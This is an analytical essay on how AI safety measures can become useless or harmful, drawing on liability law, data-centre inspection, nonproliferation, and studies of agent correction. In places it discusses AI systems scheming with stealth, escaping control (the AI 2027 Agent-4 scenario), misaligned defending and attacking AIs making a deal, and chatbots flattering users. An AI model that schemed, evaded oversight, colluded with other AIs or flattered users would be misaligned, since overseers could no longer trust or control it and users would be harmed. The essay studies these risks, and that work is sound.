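# When AI safety measures fail: becoming worthless versus becoming harmful

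## What is the difference between a safety measure that collapses and one that reverses?

AI safety measures are technical, corporate and government actions to reduce danger from artificial intelligence. They include the tests a company runs on a model before release, laws on who pays when an AI system does damage, and agreements between states on how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Almost every measure depends on a guess about how the danger will arrive. If the guess is wrong, the measure may do nothing or make matters worse. A lock on the front door does nothing against a burglar who comes through the window, and in a fire it can trap the family inside.

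A safety measure *collapses* when its direct effect on the danger falls to about zero because its designers assumed something false about the future. It *reverses* when, for the same reason, its direct effect becomes harmful. These terms are used here for convenience; most authors write "ineffective" and "counterproductive". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warns that rules on computing power could be "ineffective" if small, cheaply trained models turn out to be dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls it "counterproductive" to restrict AI tools that find software flaws, so long as those tools help defenders more than attackers.

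### Threat models and scenario assumptions

A *threat model* is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps and how fast. Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide it into a development model of how people come to build a very powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. AI companies sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that describes threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. That definition leaves out catastrophes that an AI causes of its own accord.

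Which safety measures look sensible depends on the threat model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes misuse by people from misalignment, in which the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Against misuse, the paper proposes strong security, restricted access and monitoring to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. It has a separate strategy for misalignment, since restricting who can log in does not constrain a system that is already running inside the company.

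A *scenario assumption* is something about the future that must be true for a measure to work. One measure is a ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, backed by inspection of the data centres large enough to carry them out. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that such a limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and only if the models people can train below the limit are not dangerous.

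Google DeepMind has written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, based on the claim that a model is unable to scheme. Its threat model makes a more basic assumption, that an AI can do severe harm only if it has both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the outside reviewers' own list of routes to severe harm, which they drew up partly to check that assumption. The list includes staff relying on AI so heavily that the company's safeguards decay, and human errors that leave a model room to do damage. If severe harm can happen in these ways without stealth, a test for stealth will not detect it, however well the testers run it.

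Nobody knows which scenario will come true, and CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a policy report for Europe, warns that preparing mainly for one leaves governments unprepared for the others. People therefore often want *robust* measures, which perform acceptably across many scenarios. Authors differ on what counts as acceptable.

In a given scenario, let R₀ be the danger without the measure and R₁ the danger with it, assuming that the measure changes the behavior only of the people who run it and the people whose conduct it aims to change. The *direct effect* is R₀ − R₁, which is positive when the measure works. A false assumption reduces the direct effect to about zero in a collapse and below zero in a reversal. A law that makes companies pay for harm can work only by making them more careful, so their extra care is part of its direct effect.

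Not every failure fits these definitions. A sound law that an agency lacks the staff to enforce has also failed, but the people who wrote it may have been right about the danger. Collapse can also be partial, as with the practice of testing a model before release and fixing the problems found. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine this practice in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. This practice is based on the assumption that a model's abilities come mainly from the computation and data used to train it. Increasingly, people also add abilities after training by giving the model extra computation while it works on an answer, software tools or restricted data. One new technique brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer's tests can therefore miss abilities that outsiders unlock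 later. Goemans and colleagues conclude that such testing becomes "less effective", and they want other controls alongside it.

### Strict liability in a race between two companies

A clearer case is strict liability for AI developers, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. It is one of the examples in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The essay urges people with policy proposals to write out a concrete future in which the proposal helps.

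LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that detailed safety rules require officials to know early on which precautions matter, and in a young field they often don't. Liability, by contrast, grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap ones. But liability deters a company only if it expects that someone will suffer harm and survive to sue, that a court will trace the harm back to the company, that it will have the money to pay, and that all this will outweigh whatever it would gain by taking the risk.

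AI Futures Project considers how a strict liability law, passed by Congress in 2026, would affect the scenario in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up AI research fiftyfold. OpenBrain does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned, that is, whether it pursues the goals its makers intended. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting Agent-4 down would hand the lead to DeepCent and the Chinese Communist Party. The law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does not settle this choice, and AI Futures Project finds no plausible next step in which the law averts disaster.

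The essay only briefly explains why the threat of a lawsuit fails to restrain OpenBrain, but the reason can be inferred from what the company would expect to happen. Agent-4 has harmed nobody outside the company yet, so there is no one to bring a suit. If it escapes control, the damage could exceed anything a company could pay, and there might be no working court to order payment. Meanwhile, the rival is two months away. The threat therefore has almost no effect on OpenBrain's decision in this scenario. Because the law has not made the race more dangerous either, this is a collapse and not a reversal.

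AI Futures Project concedes that a reader who finds the scenario implausible may have malicious use in mind instead, a threat model in which "those who would enforce liability still exist for long enough" to make the company bear the cost. For example, if a criminal uses a public chatbot to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital survives and sues, the developer pays, and other developers test more carefully. The statute that does nothing in the race works in this case.

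Supporters of liability can also say that it was never meant to stop races, only to deal with one part of the problem as one law among several. AI Futures Project accepts this in its essay, but asks supporters to find a scenario in which the law does make a difference, then consider how likely that scenario is and how far they had to twist the expected course of events to reach it. The essay omits another defence, that a race might produce smaller accidents before a catastrophic one, and liability would then have some effect because the victims could sue. AI Futures Project's example is a thought experiment set in a story it wrote itself. It explains how liability could come to do nothing, but does not estimate how probable that is.

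(The essay uses "collapse" more loosely than the definition above, for any proposal that comes apart once somebody fills in the details, empty slogans and bad analogies included.)

### The baseline

How badly the liability law has failed in OpenBrain's world depends on the *baseline*, the alternative it is compared with. The usual baselines are doing nothing and the best other use of the same money, staff and political effort. Compared with doing nothing, a collapsed measure makes no difference apart from the resources used to pass and run it. Compared with the best other use of those resources, it can be much worse. If Congress could have spent the same effort on a measure that would have slowed the race, the liability law falls short by the whole value of that measure. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the *opportunity cost*. A related quantity, *regret*, is the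 gap in a given scenario between the result of the chosen option and the best result available. A collapsed measure leaves little regret only if nothing else would have worked either.

Many exercises use the do-nothing baseline without saying so. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes five futures and leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. This is a reasonable way to test whether a policy helps or harms, but it can't show that another policy would have done better unless someone tests that policy too.

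The choice of baseline can also decide whether a measure looks harmful. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A, under which the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. A critic replied, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that the inspection system would let governments spy on almost everything. A co-author of the plan conceded in the comments that the two governments could start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but argued that surveillance would be even worse under most of the rival plans. Only Plan S, which aims at a much longer delay, could seriously claim to be less frightening in that respect, the co-author said. The critic was comparing Plan A with a world without universal inspection, while the co-author was comparing it with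 the other proposed plans. Both could be right, since inspection may be a reversal compared with leaving things alone and still be the least bad of the proposed plans.

### One measure, two ways to fail

Inspection of data centres also shows why it is a mistake to classify a measure permanently as one that "collapses" or one that "reverses". Inspection rests on more than one assumption, and these assumptions fail in different ways.

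One assumption, which looks sound for now, is that dangerous training needs a very large site. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. This figure is part of the argument for Plan A, but Barnett, who argues for a different regime, also finds that relatively few large centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power.

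Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, the same training would fit on one chip after about ten and a half years at the low rate, or less than three years at the high rate. This calculation ignores the memory limits of a single chip and assumes that the rate holds. Developers can also spread a training run over many smaller sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect this to challenge key assumptions behind rules on computing power. In either case, inspection would collapse because inspectors would be checking the sites they were meant to check while the dangerous work went on elsewhere.

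A measure need not collapse all at once. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a fixed level of ability, which costs less to reach every year, from the frontier, which has so far become more expensive. As long as more computation keeps producing better models, the strongest ones will come from a handful of companies that governments can watch. Inspection can therefore keep working if the danger lies in the strongest models of the day, but it becomes less effective each year if the danger lies in any model above some fixed level. Even then, some controls may remain useful. Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chip exports to stay relevant when training spreads out. A measure's *salvage value* is whatever remains useful after its scenario assumption has failed.

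The other assumption is that the inspectors, and the governments behind them, keep to their task. The critic of Plan A notes that its monitoring would give governments physical access to the unencrypted traffic of AI systems, in a world where people run their businesses and political campaigns with AI advice. By this critic's account, the plan allows the equivalent of up to 100,000 top-end chips for consumer use with a firm promise that no records are stored, and up to 100 billion for use without that promise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects to monitoring built into the chips, which at worst would give government a "backdoor" into all AI computing on that hardware. Inspection has reversed if an overseer abuses such access.

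Whether that abuse is a reversal or only a side effect depends on what counts as danger from AI. Someone who worries only about losing control of AI might call it a side effect, because the danger of a runaway system is no higher than before. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about people who use AI for their own ends, and a government that can see every AI query is that kind of danger. It seems better to count it, because a judgment of a safety measure should include the dangers from AI that it raises as well as those it lowers.

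Trying to save inspection from collapse can also push it towards reversal. Once dangerous training fits on smaller machines, governments can keep inspection working only by extending it to those machines, which Barnett acknowledges makes it more intrusive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a sympathetic summary, concedes that stopping the spread of cheap training entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

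### Direct and total effects

So far the comparison has assumed that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. In practice, people respond to a measure and to their beliefs about it. The *total effect* is the direct effect plus the effects of changes in people's beliefs, effort and choices. When a measure collapses, its direct effect is about zero, so the total effect comes from those responses. If they are harmful on balance, the measure makes the world more dangerous even though it does nothing directly.

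Limits on computing power illustrate how this could happen. Sastry and colleagues describe how buyers cut off from advanced chips smuggle them, rent them through cloud services or use larger numbers of weaker ones. Over time, export controls also give a country more reason to build its own chip industry, which the government that imposed them would not control. Close scrutiny of large training runs may also encourage research into methods that need less computation, although Sastry and colleagues note that the incentive for such research is already very strong. Together, these responses could make a limit useless and leave AI harder to control than if the government had never set one.

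Other responses depend on what people believe about a measure. *False reassurance* is the extra risk that people take because they wrongly believe a measure works. It can last as long as the *detection lag*, the time between a measure's failure and the discovery of that failure. *Crowding out* occurs when having one measure makes people less likely to adopt a stronger one. Both can happen even if the measure itself does no harm. Responses can also be good. Barnett recommends that the United States and China exchange information about their data centres, partly because the exchange would lay diplomatic groundwork for a later agreement. That benefit could outlast the usefulness of the information.

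The distinction between direct and total effects matters because the remedies differ. A measure that is harmful in itself needs to be redesigned or repealed. If the harm comes only from misplaced trust, telling people plainly that the measure has stopped working may be enough.

If the United States alone paused AI development, the pause could count as either a collapse or a reversal, even before anyone responded to it. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* observes that if China did not pause as well, the risk of an AI escaping human control might not fall. It would come instead from Chinese models, which would in time overtake the American ones. Someone who thinks such a system is equally dangerous whoever builds it would say the pause had collapsed, while someone who thinks a Chinese lead is more dangerous than an American one would say it had reversed.

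Plan A faces an objection of this sort. *Additional research for Plan A* reports researcher Tom Davidson's worry that the plan piles up "dry tinder" by letting the world's stock of AI chips grow while holding back the research that would turn them into more capable AI. If the agreement broke down, the chips' owners could quickly use them for that research, and the race that followed could be faster than the one the agreement stopped.

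The table sorts these measures by their direct effects, with doing nothing as the baseline.

| Measure | Scenario assumption | If the assumption holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | Companies expect to face victims and courts after the harm | Fewer risky releases | Collapse: the race goes on as before |
| Testing models before release | Abilities come mainly from training | Developers find dangerous abilities in time | Partial collapse: tests miss what users add later |
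| Inspection of large data centres | Dangerous training needs large sites | Inspectors can catch forbidden training | Collapse: the training happens elsewhere |
| The same inspection | Overseers keep to their task | Inspectors can catch forbidden training | Reversal: governments gain a means of mass surveillance |
| A pause by the United States alone | China pauses too | More time to make AI safe | Collapse, or reversal if a Chinese lead is more dangerous |
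| More chips, with limits on research | The agreement lasts | Wide use of AI without a sudden jump in ability | Reversal: a larger stock of chips feeds a new race |

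## How can a safety measure turn harmful?

A safety measure can turn harmful in at least three ways. It can delay a failure until the AI that fails can do more damage. It can guard against one danger in a way that makes another worse. Or it can interfere with something that was going well without it. Only interference has experimental evidence. The case against delay is a philosophical argument, and the dispute over trading one danger for another depends mostly on forecasts.

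### Delaying a failure until it does more damage

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from eventually falling. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from near the top would kill her. Anyone who is sure she will fall should therefore refuse her the chalk.

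Their argument against AI safety measures has the same shape. It has four premises:

- *Certain Failure*: an AI safety failure will happen. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- *Getting Worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- *Comparison*: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt the safety measure than if we don't.
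- *Common Decency*: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

If all four are true, nobody should adopt the measure. Its scenario assumption, that it could prevent the failure, is false because the measure only postpones the failure, and the result is a reversal.

The argument applies only to precautions that let people go on to greater danger, as chalk lets a climber go higher. Sterilising surgical instruments, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, does not make the instruments more dangerous over time. The argument may cover training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor observe, while making a different point, that such training was "instrumental in their commercial deployment", and sales help to pay for stronger models. A pause in AI development would instead stop the progress towards stronger models. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper,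 one commenter objected that a halt is the central measure safety advocates argue for, and that the climbing example fits it very poorly. Another, who works on alignment methods, accepted that those methods are open to the criticism.

Certain Failure carries most of the weight. Suppose that without the measure AI fails with probability f₀ and does damage D₀, and that with the measure it fails later, with probability f₁, and does damage D₁. Counting only the first failure, the measure reduces expected damage if

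f₁D₁ < f₀D₀.

Certain Failure sets both probabilities to 1, so the measure does harm whenever D₁ is larger than D₀. Without that premise, a measure can make up for a worse failure by making failure less likely, though the required reduction may be large. If the late failure would be ten times as bad as an early one that was otherwise certain, the measure has to bring the probability of failure below 10%. If the late failure would kill all eight billion people and the early one 10,000, the probability has to fall below about one in 800,000.

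Those numbers hold only if we stop counting at the first failure. If developers repair the damage and go on to build stronger systems, the much worse failure may still follow. Going without the measure therefore helps only if the smaller first failure stops developers from building stronger systems or changes how they build them.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups, which they call Optimism, Holism and Mitigation. Optimists reject Certain Failure. It isn't enough for them to say that safety measures make disasters rarer, because a rarer disaster is also a later one, and so a worse one. They have to hold that safety will improve faster than AI's capacity for harm grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons:

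- *Bottlenecking*: safety has to pass through fallible people, rules and off switches, which limits how reliable it can get.
- *The perfection barrier*: near-perfect safety takes ever finer control, while damage takes none. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.
- *Equilibrium fluctuation*: even if people use AI to strengthen safety as fast as the threat grows, the balance will wobble, and the later a bad spell comes, the more it destroys.

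These are good reasons to think that the risk will never reach zero, but that doesn't make failure certain. A constant risk of 10% a year makes a failure within 50 years almost certain (99.5%), but if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 81%. Bottlenecking suggests that the risk can't fall below some minimum, and any constant minimum above zero makes failure certain eventually. But if the halving risk stops falling at 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a failure is still about 74%.

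Holists grant that safety measures make the first failure worse, and look past it. Some expect people to learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Some think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. Others think that catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, so people may as well prevent the smaller disasters on the way. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this last view with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, and it is obviously the right thing to do. (They present Holism as an attack on the Comparison premise, but Holists accept that premise. What they deny is Getting Worse, since a worse first failure need not mean a worse world.)

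A Holist might hope to learn from failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every later climb too. This seems to me their weakest reply, because it treats the climbs as unrelated, and someone who learns from a fall climbs differently afterwards.

They also concede that they have no conclusive answer to someone who thinks that only a severe failure would make people stop climbing for good. They reply to those who point to AI's benefits that for every possible cure there is a possible engineered virus. They answer the terrorist example by arguing that an AI catastrophe isn't certain, and that preventing small disasters might make a large one happen sooner, because AI that looks safe attracts more funding.

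Mitigation means reducing the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they doubt that it can do much against the worst cases, because the same fallible people and institutions have to carry it out, and undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. They add that mitigation might spread failures out in time, which raises expected damage if damage grows steeply with time. For example, if damage equals the square of the years elapsed, a failure that is certain to happen in year 10 causes 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 causes 125 on average.

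But they allow an important exception for measures that also make failures less severe. Suppose someone fixes handles to the cliff. The climber gets higher with them, but she can grab one to slow her fall when she slips, so she may expect a less serious injury from a greater height. Many AI measures look more like handles than chalk. For instance, a reliable way to shut a system down encourages people to use the system, but it also limits the damage the system can do when it goes wrong.

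Two published replies to a sister paper, *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, are also relevant to the argument. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the sister paper does not substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI will come into destructive conflict with humanity. If that objection is right, Certain Failure loses much of its support. Sterri and Skjelbred find serious ethical and practical problems with using AI accidents as warning shots to win a lasting ban on advanced AI, and think that unrest over lost jobs is a more promising source of political pressure.

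An early failure may also do little good in practice. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, developers respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the AI until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Chatbots were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that ended in psychosis and suicide. If people learn this little from small failures, giving up a safety measure in order to fail early gains very little. The climbing argument therefore works much better as a warning about measures that mainly make it easier to build stronger AI than as a case against safety work in general.

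### Guarding against one danger and feeding another

Delay does harm when the failure comes anyway, but a measure can also do harm when the failure it guards against would never have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is *nonproliferation*, by which they mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. These include export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

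If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, there is an obvious case for licensing only a few companies to build it, because governments can watch a handful of companies. But if AI is an ordinary technology, the same policy reduces competition and leaves many products dependent on a few models. An attacker who finds a flaw in one model can then exploit it in every product built on that model, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The policy also means that only researchers at the licensed companies have the deep access that safety research needs. And if someone leaks a model, a society that relied on restricting access to it has few other protections.

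Promoting open models spreads power and gives defenders access to good tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could also let a superintelligence escape control. They would still promote open models "cautiously", while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Even if a government then stopped new releases, nobody could recall the models already released.

Narayanan and Kapoor think one of the two mistakes is worse than the other. They think that, with limited exceptions, nonproliferation makes AI more dangerous in the long run, even for people who fear superintelligence. They argue that developers who want to control AI centrally tend to give it more independence and more access to information. For example, a company might let its chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. This makes the system more powerful, which the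 policy was meant to prevent. Their argument is plausible for some safety designs, but it hardly applies to a simple cap on computing power, which gives an AI no new access.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, after Thompson (2026) disputed their view of AI's dangers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson agreed that AI's economic effects would be slow, but thought that its unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government powers over what companies may release. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limits on nuclear weapons are enforceable, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Restriction therefore delays access by a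 few months, and a longer delay would require government control over which models and research people may share.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that if restricting access is the main defence, a single discovery that makes training cheap could defeat it all at once, and the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". This resembles the climbing argument and has a similar weakness. The damage is greater only if people neglected their other defences while the restriction worked. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to fix their software.

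AI Futures Project had already answered the original essay in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which calls the choice between open and closed AI a strawman. The group does not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and it expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones do. The restrictions people actually propose are mostly rules that bind large companies or treaties between states. The group says these reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI, and even help open developers by holding back their biggest competitors.

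The group also disputes that spreading AI makes a society more resilient. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government can tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Giving defenders good AI may work against criminals, but it fails if the defenders' AI is also misaligned, because the attacking and defending systems could make a deal.

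This reply works well for a limit that falls on the largest companies. It works less well for licensing, which protects companies that already have licences by keeping newcomers out, and it doesn't address the worry that a treaty gives governments too much power. "Nonproliferation" covers many different policies, so each has to be judged separately by whom it restrains. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of AI is coming, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to settle it by assigning probabilities.

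Events may settle part of the dispute over whether to restrict AI or spread it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), members of both camps agree that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both camps also support measures that do not depend on which view is right, including independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. A government that adopts these first can delay choosing between restricting and spreading AI, but not indefinitely, because companies keep releasing models.

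### Interfering with what already worked

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, such as searching the web and then writing an answer. Some safety systems watch an agent and step in when it seems about to go wrong. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether stepping in helps. The study covers ordinary task failures, not catastrophes, but it measures how stepping in can make things worse.

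The researchers trained a small language model as a critic to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful example, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tested each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for four versions in total.

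The researchers ran three agents on three sets of tasks: 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several sources; 30 from GAIA, which involve web browsing and other tools; and 202 household chores in the ALFWorld simulator. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, averaged over repeated runs.

| Tasks | Agent | No correction | With correction (worst to best version) |
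|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

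Correction never improved the results on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it made MiniMax's far worse. On the household chores, where the agents nearly always failed, it made little difference or helped slightly.

The explanation is that a correction can rescue a task that was going to fail, but can also spoil one that was going to succeed. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without correction. Let *r* be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that correction turns into successes. Let *d* be the disruption rate, the share of successes that correction turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

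*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

Correction helps if *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, which rearranges to

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In one run on HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded on 58 of 100 questions without correction. Correction fixed 7 of the 42 failures (a 17% recovery rate) but turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures (a 19% disruption rate), a net loss of four. At those rates, correction would have helped only if Qwen had failed on more than 53% of the questions, and it failed on 42%.

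Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues observed came from interrupting an agent in its first steps, when it already had the right answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man", one agent correctly answered "Gweilo" at once. The system interrupted it three times, and the agent ended up giving Chinese characters where the question called for English. Sometimes the interruptions used up all the steps the agent was allowed. On HotPotQA, the share of questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

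A better critic would not have helped much. When Qwen was interrupted at random, as often as the critic had interrupted it, it got 49% of its HotPotQA answers right, compared with 51% with the critic in the same comparison. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and picking the better result could have raised it by 7 to 11 points, because this doesn't interrupt the agent.

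The exact thresholds are less reliable than the results in the table. Vasudev and colleagues report that, with MiniMax, correction spoiled 7.3 tasks for every one it rescued. The formula needs rates, and this is a ratio of task counts, so using it to get a required failure rate of 88% would be a mistake. MiniMax's pooled rates for HotPotQA and GAIA, 35% disruption and 12% recovery, give about 74%. These rates are also uncertain, because the counts behind them are 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, a ratio of about 1 to 1 rather than 7.3 to 1.

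The rates also don't carry over well from one kind of task to another. Qwen's pooled rates imply that correction should help when Qwen fails on more than 56% of tasks, but it failed on 81% of the GAIA tasks and correction still made it worse. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks of the kind the agent will do. In one such trial, with Qwen on the household chores, the threshold was 82% and the failure rate was 89%, so they predicted a gain. The full test showed a small one, of up to 2.8 points.

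The formula implies that if an agent's failure rate falls while the recovery and disruption rates stay the same, a correction system that helped the agent when it was weak will eventually harm it. The system relies on the assumption that the agent fails often, which becomes false as the agent improves. A company that tested the system once and kept it through several upgrades might not notice that it had become harmful.

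The formula also gives equal weight to a rescued task and a spoiled one, which is reasonable for trivia questions but not for disasters. If preventing one failure is worth *w* lost successes, correction helps when *prw* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*. With MiniMax's pooled rates and a *w* of 100, correction helps once the agent fails on about 3% of tasks. The study is therefore a reason to interrupt sparingly when the stakes are low, but not a reason to avoid stopping an agent that may be about to do something catastrophic.

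### Safety instructions that changed sign between languages

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports another reversal that depended on the setting. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment. Fukui is a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, some of whom learn to talk convincingly about remorse without changing what they do. Fukui wanted to know whether safety instructions could have a similar effect on AI agents, improving what they say while their behaviour as a group gets worse.

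In the first of four experiments, Fukui ran 150 simulations of groups of ten agents and varied how many had safety instructions. An index of "collective pathology" measured how badly each group behaved. The problems that concern Fukui include suppressing dissent and violating boundaries. Groups with more safety-instructed agents scored 1.84 standard deviations lower on the index in English, but 0.77 higher in Japanese.

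Earlier research on language had mostly found that safety measures stopped working. Fukui cites a study in which translating dangerous requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safety filters 79% of the time. In the Japanese simulations, however, the safety instructions seem to have done harm.

The Japanese result is much less certain than the English one. Its p-value is 0.038, so if the instructions had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. When Fukui repeated the test on three model families, the English improvement appeared in all of them, but the Japanese deterioration depended on the model. The results therefore don't show that safety instructions backfire in Japanese generally.

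A larger experiment covered 16 languages in 1,174 simulations. The instructions improved group behaviour in eight languages. In the other eight, they either made it worse or had no clear effect. Fukui groups these two outcomes together, but the difference matters when deciding whether to keep the instructions, because they must be removed in languages where they do harm but can stay with little downside where they do nothing.

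Fukui also tried to fix the problem by telling some agents to think as individuals. Those agents became the main source of the group's bad behaviour, and conformity stayed above 84%. Fukui suspects that vague appeals to harmony are part of the problem. An agent that says "let's support each other" after one member has bullied another sounds caring but leaves the bullying unchallenged. The conversations were simulated, and the instructions were given in a prompt rather than through training, so the results are weak evidence of how deployed systems behave. They do show that a developer who tests safety instructions only in English, or on only one model, could miss a reversal in another language or model.

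## Why do claims of robustness screen for harm and pass over uselessness?

A policy meant to be robust can fail in some futures by doing harm or by doing nothing. Some published definitions and tests of robustness focus mainly on harm.

### What authors mean by "robust"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to prefer policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. The second half of that phrase allows a measure that has become useless to qualify. Inspections of large data centres, for example, would still count as robust after dangerous training had moved to small ones, as long as the inspections did no harm.

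The rule requires a policy's direct effect to be positive if the assumptions hold and at least zero if they fail. Having no policy would meet the second requirement, because its effect is zero in every future. The rule also doesn't account for how likely the assumptions are to hold, so a measure that helps in one future out of a hundred passes as easily as one that helps in ninety-nine, provided neither does harm in the rest.

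Wasted money could count as a harm, in which case every collapsed measure fails. The wording allows that reading, and elsewhere in the essay Narayanan and Kapoor set a higher bar. They sort proposals for making society more resilient into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies, meaning that they will help whatever happens with AI. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The fourth group contains policies, such as releasing open models, that help if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. None of the four groups is for policies that help in one future and do nothing in another.

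Such policies are probably common. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, writes that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that any given strategy will more likely work in only some of them.

Even people who expect a measure to fail can count it as robust. In the essay that sets out common ground between the two camps, Kapoor and colleagues describe many actions as "sensible in any possible future world". They all support, for example, developing ways to control AI systems even if nobody has solved alignment. The *AI 2027* camp expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, but it can consistently support the work because the controls would help with weaker systems first. However, "sensible" describes the decision to develop a measure, and a sensible decision can still produce one that does nothing against the most dangerous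 systems.

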